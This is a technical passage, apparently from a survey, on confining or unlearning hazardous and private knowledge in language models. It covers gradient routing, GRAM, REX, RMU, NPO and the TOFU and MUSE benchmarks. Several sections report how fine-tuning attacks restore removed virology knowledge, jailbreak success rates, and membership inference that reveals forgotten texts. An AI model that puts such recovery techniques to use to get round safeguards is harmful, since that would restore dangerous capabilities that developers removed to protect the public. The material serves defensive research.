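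Restrictions by one developer or country may move the work elsewhere. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* (2026) gives biosafety constraints as one reason ESM and Evo models have been of limited use in virology, and introduces LucaVirus, a model built specifically for viruses. The developers of another virus model, *Protein Set Transformer*, judged its risk low partly because only 0.2% of its training viruses infect humans. But a small share of the data can still affect a model, since Maiwald and colleagues measurably changed one by removing 0.11% of its data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their rules can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar ones.

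## Confining dangerous knowledge to removable parts of a model

Filtering produces a model with one fixed set of knowledge. A developer who wants a version with advanced virology for a vetted biosecurity laboratory, and a version without it for everyone else, has to train two models. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, this would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models. A filter also depends on labels that are never complete, and the model learns from every document the filter misses.

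Several research groups have therefore tried letting the model learn the dangerous subject, but only in weights that the developer can later delete. The developer then needs only one training run to produce both a complete model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

### How gradient routing works

Most of this work builds on gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*. It has four steps:

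1. Before training, the developer reserves some of the model's weights for the dangerous subject.
2. A person or a classifier labels the training examples that deal with the subject.
3. When the model trains on a labelled example, the software lets that example change only the reserved weights.
4. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights.

Gradient routing multiplies the change that each example $x$ would make to the weights, its gradient $g(x)$, by a mask $m(x)$:

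$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, m(x) \odot g(x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists element by element. For a virology paper, the mask is 1 at every reserved weight and 0 everywhere else, so training on the paper leaves the general weights unchanged. The model still uses all its weights to predict the paper's text, so the reserved weights only have to learn what the general weights don't already supply.

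Gradient routing can also work on text that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues trained a model in which the word "California" could affect only one number in the middle layers' internal activity. After training, that number was also closely tied to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this absorption. Once the reserved weights are good at predicting part of a subject, they also help predict related text, so the general weights have fewer errors to learn from.

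An early test on virology was only partly successful. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", in a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting the reserved weights at first harmed the model's predictions of ordinary web text more than its predictions of virology text. A short round of fine-tuning repaired most of the general damage. The model stayed somewhat worse at virology even after retraining on two virology documents, but retraining on so few is a very weak attack.

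### Masking the weights directly

Cloud and colleagues blocked the learning signal on its way back through the layers, which also disturbed the updates to other weights and let some information reach the general ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoid this with selective gradient masking (SGTM). They compute the whole gradient normally and then set the part for the general weights to zero. They also treat uncertain examples separately:

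| Training text | Weights that predict it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the dangerous subject | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as harmless | General only | General only |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | All | All |

Training on harmless text with the reserved weights switched off prepares the model to work without them. For unlabelled text, SGTM relies on absorption.

To measure how well this works, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

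$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

A filter that missed the same stories would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. However, the method made the models' English somewhat worse.

In a second experiment, which used labels from a real classifier, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. SGTM removed more of it than a filter that dropped the biology articles, and more than a stricter filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It also kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter did. SGTM needed about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance as an ordinary model.

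They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture that was half biology, until each predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything:

| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, a common unlearning method | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter for biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Undoing SGTM took seven times as much retraining as undoing RMU, and about as much as undoing filtering. About 137 million of the 3.7 billion tokens in the original training data, or 3.7%, were biology. Undoing SGTM took about two thirds that much biology text, which suggests that the model had to relearn most of the subject.

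### A module for each subject

SGTM reserves weights for one subject. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), the method that Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, reserve separate weights for several. Every layer has a large general block $E_{\text{core}}$ and, next to it, a small module $E_i$ for each dangerous subject. The layer adds up their outputs:

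$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

The switch $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. Training on a virology paper switches on the virology module and always updates it. It also updates the general weights some of the time, because never updating them makes the whole model slightly worse, while always updating them spreads too much virology knowledge outside the module. Training on general text sometimes switches on a random module, so that the general weights learn to work with or without one.

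Roland and colleagues score the result with a compute ratio. Suppose an ordinary model trains on all the data for 10,000 steps. If a GRAM model with its virology module off predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 6,000 steps, its compute ratio for virology is

$$\frac{6{,}000}{10{,}000} = 0.6.$$

A ratio of 1 means the two models are equally good. The last part of training usually improves predictions only a little, so a ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that the model has lost 40% of its virology knowledge. Even successful removal doesn't bring the ratio close to zero, because much of a virology paper is ordinary English.

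The first experiment used two million children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own module. One test story begins with a boy, Samuel, who hears a strange whirring outside his home. The model continued it with Samuel meeting a small alien when the module for alien encounters was on, and seeing tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three alternatives. Filtering meant training five separate models. LoRA adapters are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a finished model, in this case a filtered one, to add a missing topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes an already trained model's predictions on the unwanted topics as uncertain as possible. The table shows average compute ratios:

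| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to filtering's in every column. The adapter model's low ratios for removed topics overstate its success, because it was also clearly worse at general stories. Retraining almost completely undid MaxEnt's effect.

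### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code

The more realistic test used models with 800 million weights. Their training data contained 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialist code. GRAM and the LoRA adapters removed knowledge of these subjects nearly as well as filtering did, with a fifth of the training compute. General performance stayed close to that of the ordinary model.

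GRAM also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt again lost most of its effect. This attack used only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with 305 million tokens in the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models. Roland and colleagues expect that a much larger attack would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

They repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM performed about as well as filtering at every size, and the compute ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew. These results are encouraging, but the ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The larger models also recovered less when retrained, partly because the test kept the attack the same size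 while the training data grew about a hundredfold.

### Sixteen configurations and who gets them

A model with four modules that can each be on or off has $2^4 = 16$ configurations. Producing them all by filtering would take 16 training runs. A company could store one GRAM model and switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and the cybersecurity module for a firm that defends networks. Everyone else would use the model with all four modules off. This is more precise than giving trusted customers a generally stronger model, because the vaccine laboratory doesn't need techniques for attacking computers.

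This approach only works if modules can be combined. Roland and colleagues never trained the model with all four modules on, yet it was as good at virology with all four as with the virology module alone. When they used LoRA adapters instead, the model got worse at every subject with all the adapters on. The main results cover six of the sixteen configurations (no module, each one alone, and all four), so combinations of two or three remain largely untested.

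A developer would have to delete the modules from a model before publishing its weights. It would also have to guard any copies it kept, because anyone with the public weights could restore the knowledge by adding a leaked module.

Separate modules are practical for a handful of broad subjects, but private records would need millions of them. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) addresses this by giving each of about six million Wikipedia articles its own combination of 100 units from a shared pool of 8,000 in each layer. Switching off an article's combination mostly removed the facts found only in that article and kept those that other articles also contained. This suits removing a phone number that appears on a single page, but if the number appears on several pages, the developer has to find them all.

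### When half the labels are missing

Roland and colleagues also removed the labels from half of the training data for models with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM trained on it with every module switched on and able to learn. With all modules or adapters off, GRAM's compute ratio for the dangerous subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering and LoRA. Its ratio for general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 instead of 0.99.

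This is probably the strongest argument for removable modules, since with complete labels they only do as well as filtering. However, the researchers removed the labels at random. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of documents, such as those with unusual vocabulary, and a module might fail to absorb the same ones. Roland and colleagues leave this question for future work. The Wikipedia experiment with SGTM suggests that absorption still works with some realistic labeling errors.

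They also conclude that unlabelled text mostly ended up in the relevant module. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because it measured the model only with all the modules off. If virology knowledge had leaked into the cybersecurity module, it would have counted as removed, but a customer with access to that module would still get it.

### From predicting text to answering questions

The SGTM and GRAM experiments measure how well a model predicts the next word. That skill usually correlates with ability on real tasks, but measuring it doesn't test that ability directly. Nobody has yet shown how GRAM interacts with the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any production model and says it isn't sure it ever will.

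*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method, REX, on exam questions and much larger models. REX also avoids training from scratch by starting from a finished mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues add eight new experts to every layer, copied from the experts that the router uses more for hazardous text than for general text. They then train the model further with masked gradients, which concentrates the hazardous knowledge in the copies, and delete the copies.

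Deleting the experts is not enough. In the open-weight model Qwen3.5, it lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2% to 62.9%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. Jin and colleagues therefore apply a light version of RMU afterwards, which brings the score down to 32.4%. They then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, without life-science material:

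| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP biology before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, experts attached during fine-tuning and deleted afterwards | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| REX, experts already deleted | 32.4% | 63.0% |

Only the developer can achieve the headline result of 42.8%, because only the developer has the experts to attach. The last row is closer to what happens when somebody downloads the public model and fine-tunes it. REX still does better than RMU there, but more than half of the removed score returns even though the new data contains no biology. An attacker with biology papers could presumably recover more.

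### Knowledge that may not separate

A removable module helps only if the dangerous knowledge can be separated from the rest. Cloud and colleagues note that knowledge of biology includes much of what someone would need to build a biological weapon. They argue that routing could isolate a narrower part of this knowledge than filtering can, but they do not claim that routing avoids the trade-off. Roland and colleagues leave open whether subjects such as biology and virology are too closely related for any method, including filtering, to separate cleanly.

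REX lowered three models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the test's questions but accounted for 57–75% of the lost points. In one of these models, Intern-S2, accuracy on those subjects was 68.2% after REX and 85.8% after the light RMU alone. A biology student would therefore get a noticeably worse model. Vetted users would lose much less, because the complete versions, with the experts still attached, scored only 2.3 to 6.0 points below the original models on the hazardous questions after the same fine-tuning.

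## Unlearning: changing a trained model so that it forgets

Filters and removable modules only help if developers set them up before training. If a finished model outputs the choir secretary's phone number, the reliable remedy is to delete the page containing it from the training data and retrain the model, but few developers can afford to do that for one number. Unlearning instead changes the weights of the finished model.

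People use the word both for removing the influence of certain records and for removing a whole body of knowledge.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Removing certain records is the goal with the clearer definition. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the training data, $S$ the forget set and $U$ the unlearning method. The method achieves exact unlearning if

$$U(A(D), S) \quad\text{and}\quad A(D \setminus S)$$

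have the same probability distribution. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. Giving the same answers to a list of test questions is not enough, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out.

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference between the two distributions. One common version borrows the inequality from differential privacy. For every set $M$ of possible models,

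$$\Pr[U(A(D), S) \in M] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in M] + \delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two sides swapped. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, unlearning can make any outcome at most about 11% likelier than retraining would.

Unlearning methods for large language models rarely come with such a proof. Researchers usually run tests instead, and many of these check only whether the model has stopped giving the right answers.

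### Whether the word is overused

In their June 2026 position paper, Yoon and colleagues argue that a model that doesn't answer hasn't necessarily unlearned anything. They imagine a company that trains a model on mathematical solutions copied without permission from another company's model, and later has to make it unlearn them. The model passes the usual tests if it refuses to answer the questions those solutions came from, but it may still be better at other problems because it trained on them. A model retrained without the copied solutions wouldn't have that advantage, so a properly unlearned model shouldn't either.

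Yoon and colleagues also object that many requests to forget have no natural boundary. If a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, somebody has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital, and the training records don't determine the answer. They would therefore call such work suppression, editing or refusal, depending on the method.

The most practical of the several replies they discuss is that keeping the information from users is often enough. They accept this, but want a different name for it. Xu and colleagues keep the broad term for a reason that is harder to dismiss. A fact or an ability may come from records that nobody can identify, so some requests can't specify a forget set. Xu and colleagues ask researchers to state what they tried to remove and which claims their tests can support.

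Yoon and colleagues are right that a claim of unlearning means little without a stated standard of comparison. Their vocabulary seems less likely to be adopted, because Triantafillou and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for almost exactly the uses that Yoon and colleagues want to exclude.

### Exact unlearning with sums and shards

Cao and Yang named the process in their 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. In one of their examples, a colleague lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* The colleague kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he had deleted the search.

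Cao and Yang's method works for learning algorithms that use the data only through a few sums. A simple spam filter, for instance, can count how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail. To forget one email, the filter subtracts that email's words from the counts and recalculates its scores. They applied the method to a detector of malicious web code, where forgetting one example took less than a second, compared with over a day for retraining.

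A neural network has no such sums. Each change to its weights depends on the weights that all the earlier changes produced, so there is no fixed contribution to subtract. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, instead made retraining cheaper with a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training):

1. Divide the training data into shards, with each record in only one of them.
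2. Train a separate model on each shard, without passing anything between the models.
3. Within each shard, add the data in slices, and save the weights before adding each slice.
4. To make a prediction, let the models vote.
5. To delete a record, go back to the weights saved before its slice and retrain that one model from there.

This is exact, because the other models never saw the record.

With 20 shards, deleting one record means retraining on a twentieth of the data, or 5%. Slicing reduces the average cost by up to another third. The saving shrinks when a developer collects several requests and handles them together, because they usually fall in different shards. With $m$ shards and $r$ requests, the expected share of the data to retrain on is about

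$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^r.$$

For 20 shards this gives:

| Requests handled together | Share of the data to retrain on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 18 | 60% |
| 60 | 95% |

Bourtoule and colleagues also found that the benefit disappears above about three requests per shard. With 20 shards and 50 slices, they handled 8 requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and 18 requests on pictures of house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of pictures in a thousand categories, they handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster, and the share of pictures with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points.

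The loss of accuracy on ImageNet shows why SISA doesn't suit a large language model. Each of the 20 models learns from only a twentieth of the data, and combining their votes doesn't match one model trained on all of it. All 20 would also have to run for every token of an answer, which adds to operating costs, as *DP2Unlearning* (2025) notes. Using fewer shards makes the models better but means each deletion requires more retraining, and *SoK* (2026) concludes that this trade-off limits SISA as models and datasets grow. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), such methods are rarely practical for modern language models, partly because of the storage they need.

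SISA also works best when the information is in one place. If the secretary's number appears on three web pages, these will probably be in three different shards, and the developer has to retrain 15% of the system. Virology would be in all 20 shards, so the developer would have to retrain everything to remove it.

SISA makes more sense for fine-tuning. A hospital could keep one general model, train a small set of extra weights on each shard of its patient notes, and retrain only one set when a patient withdraws. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that most methods of this type focus on further training of an existing model. The hospital would have to set this up in advance, because SISA can't divide a model after training.

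### Gradient ascent

Almost all approximate methods fine-tune the finished model to make a sum of two losses as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

The first term rewards the model for forgetting the data in the forget set. The second penalises it for getting worse on the retain set, the data it should still handle well, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty.

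The simplest forget loss reverses pretraining. For a prompt $x$ and its continuation $y$ in the forget set, gradient ascent uses

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. Making this number smaller makes the continuation less probable. The name comes from the fact that the method climbs the same prediction error that pretraining descends.

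The logarithm has no lowest value, so the loss can keep falling. After the probability has dropped to one in a million, lowering it to one in a trillion reduces the loss by the same amount again. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows for a simple classifier that the gradient from an example stays about the same size after the classifier has forgotten it. The weights therefore keep changing at a steady rate, and because the model's other abilities depend on the same weights, they are soon lost too.

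In one experiment, Llama 2 7B had to forget two of 200 invented authors. It came closest to a model retrained without them at the sixth step, then moved rapidly away from it. If unlearning continues much further, models produce gibberish. A developer can stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in which step is the right one to stop at.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a method for training chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO treats each text in the forget set as a worse answer and does without the better one. Its forget loss is

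$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^\beta\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_0$ is the probability under the original model and $\beta$ is a positive setting. The ratio $r$ starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. The loss can't go below zero, because $r^\beta$ can't.

More important in practice is how hard the loss pushes. Compared with gradient ascent, NPO multiplies the push from each example by

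$$\frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, this factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the text has become ten times less probable, and 0.02 once it has become a hundred times less probable. Examples that the model has already forgotten therefore barely affect the weights. In a simple model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights drift in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps with NPO, but in proportion to the number of steps with gradient ascent. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

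Even when the drift is slower, developers still have to decide when to stop training. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, include a stopping rule in their method, MASC. At each position in a text to be forgotten, MASC compares the true next token with the model's best alternatives, and pushes the true token down only while it is clearly ahead. Training ends when the true token leads at few enough positions.

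This limits how often a passage can come out word for word. If the true token has a probability of at most $\rho$ at $n$ positions of the passage, the whole passage has a probability of at most $\rho^n$. For a 50-token suffix with $\rho = 0.5$ at 40 positions, the bound is less than one in a trillion. The bound doesn't cover paraphrases. MASC also checks an average over only 8 to 16 forgotten texts before it stops, so a particular passage may be forgotten less thoroughly than the average.

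### RMU and circuit breaking

Gradient ascent and NPO change the probabilities of a model's outputs. Li and colleagues developed RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which intervenes earlier by disrupting the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Later layers need these activations to process a text.

RMU first picks a random direction $u$ and keeps it fixed. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the activations at token $t$ in one chosen layer, and $h_0(t)$ the activations of the original model at the same place. The two losses are

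$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 \quad\text{on hazardous text,}$$

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2 \quad\text{on ordinary text.}$$

The number $c$ sets how large the misdirected activations become. Training changes the weights in only three layers. Afterward, the later layers receive large, meaningless numbers when the model processes hazardous text, but nearly the same numbers as before when it processes ordinary text.

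For biology, Li and colleagues used research papers as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They tested the resulting model on WMDP, their benchmark of proxy questions, and on MMLU, a broad academic test. Random guessing would score about 25% on both.

| Model | WMDP biology, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
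| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The best of three older methods lowered Zephyr's biology score only to 43.8%, and it cut the model's conversation score from 7.33 out of 10 to 1.43. After RMU, the conversation score was still 7.10.

The average MMLU score doesn't show all of the damage. RMU preserved the model's knowledge of general biology but removed introductory virology, which a nursing student might need. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure that the safety benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's other abilities.

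In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue that RMU's misdirected activations lower the model's confidence in each token it predicts, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU works less well in the middle and later layers, and proposed a variant that works in most layers.

The WMDP scores fit this explanation. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so a model that knew no biology but could still compare the answers might do better than 31%. RMU seems to leave the model confused by questions on the subject, which differs from the ignorance of a model that never studied it. Yoon and colleagues therefore classify RMU as obfuscation.

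Circuit breaking, which Andy Zou and others introduced in 2024, is a close relative. Its authors wanted to interrupt a model while it is producing a harmful answer, so they trained on examples of such answers. Instead of pushing the activations towards a chosen direction, the method pushes them away from their original one:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0, \cos(h_\theta(t), h_0(t))\right)\right]$$

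The cosine is 1 when the new and old activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At right angles the loss is zero and training stops pushing the activations apart, so circuit breaking has a built-in limit, as NPO does. The retain loss again holds the activations steady on ordinary text. Circuit breaking is meant to make a model that starts on a harmful answer produce nonsense instead of finishing it. Separate tests are needed to tell whether RMU or circuit breaking removes the knowledge from the weights.

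### TOFU's invented authors

Researchers can score unlearning by comparing the model with one retrained without the forgotten data, but repeating pretraining takes far too much compute. TOFU, a 2024 benchmark, uses invented data instead. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictional authors, each with 20 questions and answers. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all 200, then has it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the pretraining data contains nothing about these authors, fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on the remaining authors gives a true comparison with little compute.

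TOFU's main score, forget quality, uses the truth ratio, which compares how probable a model finds the true answer and several false ones. Computing it for every forgotten question gives one distribution for the unlearned model and another for the retrained model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then looks at the largest gap between the two cumulative curves:

$$\max_x \left| F_{\text{unlearned}}(x) - F_{\text{retrained}}(x) \right|$$

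Forget quality is the p-value of this test. Researchers treat a value above 0.05 as success, since the difference between the two models is then not statistically significant.

Passing this test is easier when there is less to forget. Two authors account for only 40 questions, so the curves can differ by about 0.30 before the p-value drops below 0.05. With 300 questions, the most that Zhang and colleagues used, the limit is about 0.11. This may partly explain why several older methods passed when forgetting 1% of the authors but failed at 5%.

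Zhang and colleagues found that when the model had to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that passed and kept most of the model's general ability. After they adjusted the weight of the retain loss, the method passed even at 90%. Surprisingly, the retain loss also improved the forgetting. They suggest that it preserves the usual form of an answer, so the model replies to a question about a forgotten author with a fluent sentence and the wrong facts, as a retrained model does.

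### MUSE's six criteria

MUSE, another benchmark from 2024, uses real text: BBC news articles in one part and the Harry Potter books in the other. It has six criteria:

- The model no longer reproduces the forgotten text word for word.
- It can no longer answer questions about what the text says.
- Nobody can tell from the model that the text was once in its training data (no privacy leakage).
- The model keeps its knowledge of the retain set.
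- The method still works when the forget set is large.
- It still works when several requests arrive one after another.

The privacy criterion uses membership inference. Let AUC be the probability that an attack ranks a forgotten text above a text the model never saw, so that 0.5 is pure guessing. MUSE compares the unlearned model with a retrained one:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

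Suppose the retrained model has an AUC of 0.5. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.9 has a leakage of 0.8, because it still gives the forgotten texts higher probabilities than unseen text. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.1 has a leakage of −0.8, which is just as revealing, because it gives the forgotten texts much lower probabilities than unseen text. Pushing a record's probability as low as possible is therefore bad for privacy, since an attacker can work out which texts somebody asked the model to forget.

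Yoon and colleagues point out that MUSE is inconsistent about this. It compares privacy leakage with that of a retrained model, but for wording and knowledge it simply counts a lower score as better. They add that some later studies using TOFU leave out the retrained model.

### Recent results and the cost in general ability

Di Gennaro and colleagues ran most of these methods on both benchmarks in 2026. The first table gives their TOFU results for Llama 2 7B, which had to forget 10% of the authors. The overlap column shows how much of the true answer's wording appears in the model's answer, from 0 to 1. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference.

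| Model | Overlap with the true answer | Probability of the true answer | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.976 | 0.990 | 0.628 |
| Retrained | 0.399 | 0.148 | 0.613 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.670 | 0.171 | 0.459 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.402 | 0.208 | 0.561 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.638 | 0.287 | 0.516 |
| SimNPO | 0.651 | 0.503 | 0.596 |
| RMU | 0.920 | 0.897 | 0.618 |
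| MASC | 0.371 | 0.328 | 0.666 |

A good result is close to the retrained model's row, and no method achieves that in every column. Gradient ascent with a retain loss had a truth ratio of 0.514, almost the same as the original model's 0.519 and far from the retrained model's 0.681, though it otherwise looks good. MASC came closest on that measure, with 0.633, and took 88 seconds, while the others took between 305 and 983. The model it produced has higher general ability than the original, so the fine-tuning evidently did something besides making the model forget.

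The scores on MUSE's news articles run from 0 to 100:

| Model | Word-for-word copying, forgotten articles | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Knowledge of retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.3 | 66.5 | 54.9 |
| Retrained | 20.3 | 32.6 | 55.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with retain loss | 6.3 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| SimNPO | 8.0 | 45.8 | 37.0 |
| RMU | 27.2 | 47.8 | 42.0 |
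| MASC | 1.1 | 19.4 | 23.1 |

NPO without a retain loss destroyed the model, as gradient ascent did. Its limited loss slows the damage, but evidently can't prevent it in a long enough run. With a retain loss, the NPO model kept most of its knowledge of other articles, but also most of what it should have forgotten. MASC forgot more than the retrained model, and lost over half of its knowledge of the retained articles.

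The trade-off was much milder on the Harry Potter books. NPO with a retain loss reduced word-for-word copying from 99.7 to 0 and still scored 67.7 on retained knowledge, compared with 68.7 for the retrained model. One likely reason for the difference is that BBC articles are similar to one another, so it is hard to change how a model handles some without affecting the rest.

Larger models seem to lose less general ability during unlearning. Di Gennaro and colleagues repeated the TOFU experiment with Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, using MASC and SimNPO. Before unlearning, the larger models reproduced the answers more exactly. Afterwards, models of all sizes retained about equally little about the forgotten authors, and the larger ones kept more general ability. This is encouraging, but the models had only just learned about these invented authors in fine-tuning, and facts from pretraining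 may be harder to remove.

A developer who needs only a specialised model can avoid part of the trade-off by giving up general ability. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) keep only a chosen field, such as medicine, and make the model forget the rest. They use text generated by the model as the forget set, assuming that it reflects the model's knowledge. The method trains the model to spread its predictions on that text as evenly as possible across all tokens, while ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions preserves its medical knowledge.

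Before unlearning, jailbreaks of Llama 3.2 1B worked in 52.5% and 51.1% of attempts on two sets of harmful questions. Exclusive unlearning reduced these rates to 0.0% and 0.3%, while unlearning from a list of 40,000 harmful examples reduced them to 21.0% and 22.9%. After exclusive unlearning, the model's average score on four medical exams fell only slightly, from 36.7% to 36.1%. Sasaki and colleagues say the method suits general-purpose models less well because it removes harmless knowledge along with the harmful. It might also be a poor defence against misuse of medical knowledge itself, which it keeps.

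### One address and the whole of virology

Suppose a model has memorised a choir secretary's home address and gives it in 40% of its answers to a certain prompt. A developer runs NPO with the choir's contact page as the forget set and other web pages as the retain set. A model that had never seen the page might name a plausible street in the village and guess the address correctly once in 2,000 tries. The developer should stop when the unlearned model reaches that rate. If the probability keeps falling, to one in a trillion, the address will be less likely than any other in the village, and someone who tests every house could notice the difference. If the model also forgets the treasurer's address, the method has removed more than it should.

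If the developer runs the same program with a thousand virology papers as the forget set, and it works as precisely as before, only the text of those papers becomes improbable. The model still has the virology it learned from other sources. The forgetting has to extend to papers outside the forget set, but not to information about vaccines and hand-washing. Only the developer's choice of retain set marks this boundary in the algorithm.

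When the goal is to delete a whole subject, forgetting should therefore spread to similar text, although the same spread is a fault when deleting an address. Li and colleagues designed RMU to delete subjects, and gave it no WMDP questions to train on so that it would have to generalise. It cut Zephyr's biology score to near chance. In Di Gennaro and colleagues' TOFU test, however, RMU hardly worked, and the model still gave the true answers a probability of 0.897.

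Different settings may explain some of this, but the data probably matter more. RMU has to scramble activations on one kind of text and preserve them on another, and Li and colleagues found that it works better when the two are clearly different. Virology papers are clearly different from Wikipedia articles, but TOFU's forgotten and retained authors have profiles of the same form. The forgotten and retained BBC articles are also similar to each other, and RMU reduced knowledge of the forgotten ones by 28% and knowledge of the retained ones by 24%.

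## Tests of whether unlearned information is gone

After RMU, the Zephyr model answered WMDP's biology questions little better than chance. Either its weights no longer held the answers, or the answers were still there and something stopped the model from giving them. Unlearning removes information if nobody can extract more of it from the changed model than from one that never trained on it; otherwise, it only suppresses the information.

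A model can suppress information without any filter on its output. Each token passes through dozens of layers before the model predicts the next one, so the model may compute the choir secretary's phone number in the middle layers and then lower the probability of the correct digits in the last few. Gradient ascent and NPO train a model to make the right answer improbable, however it does so, and suppressing an answer in the last layers is probably easier than erasing it.

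A model's answers are weak evidence that unlearned information is gone. In 2025, Bruce Lee and others trained a model that knew a subject to imitate the outputs of one that had never been trained on it, but a little fine-tuning still restored the knowledge. Researchers therefore test for the information in ways that the unlearning method didn't cover.

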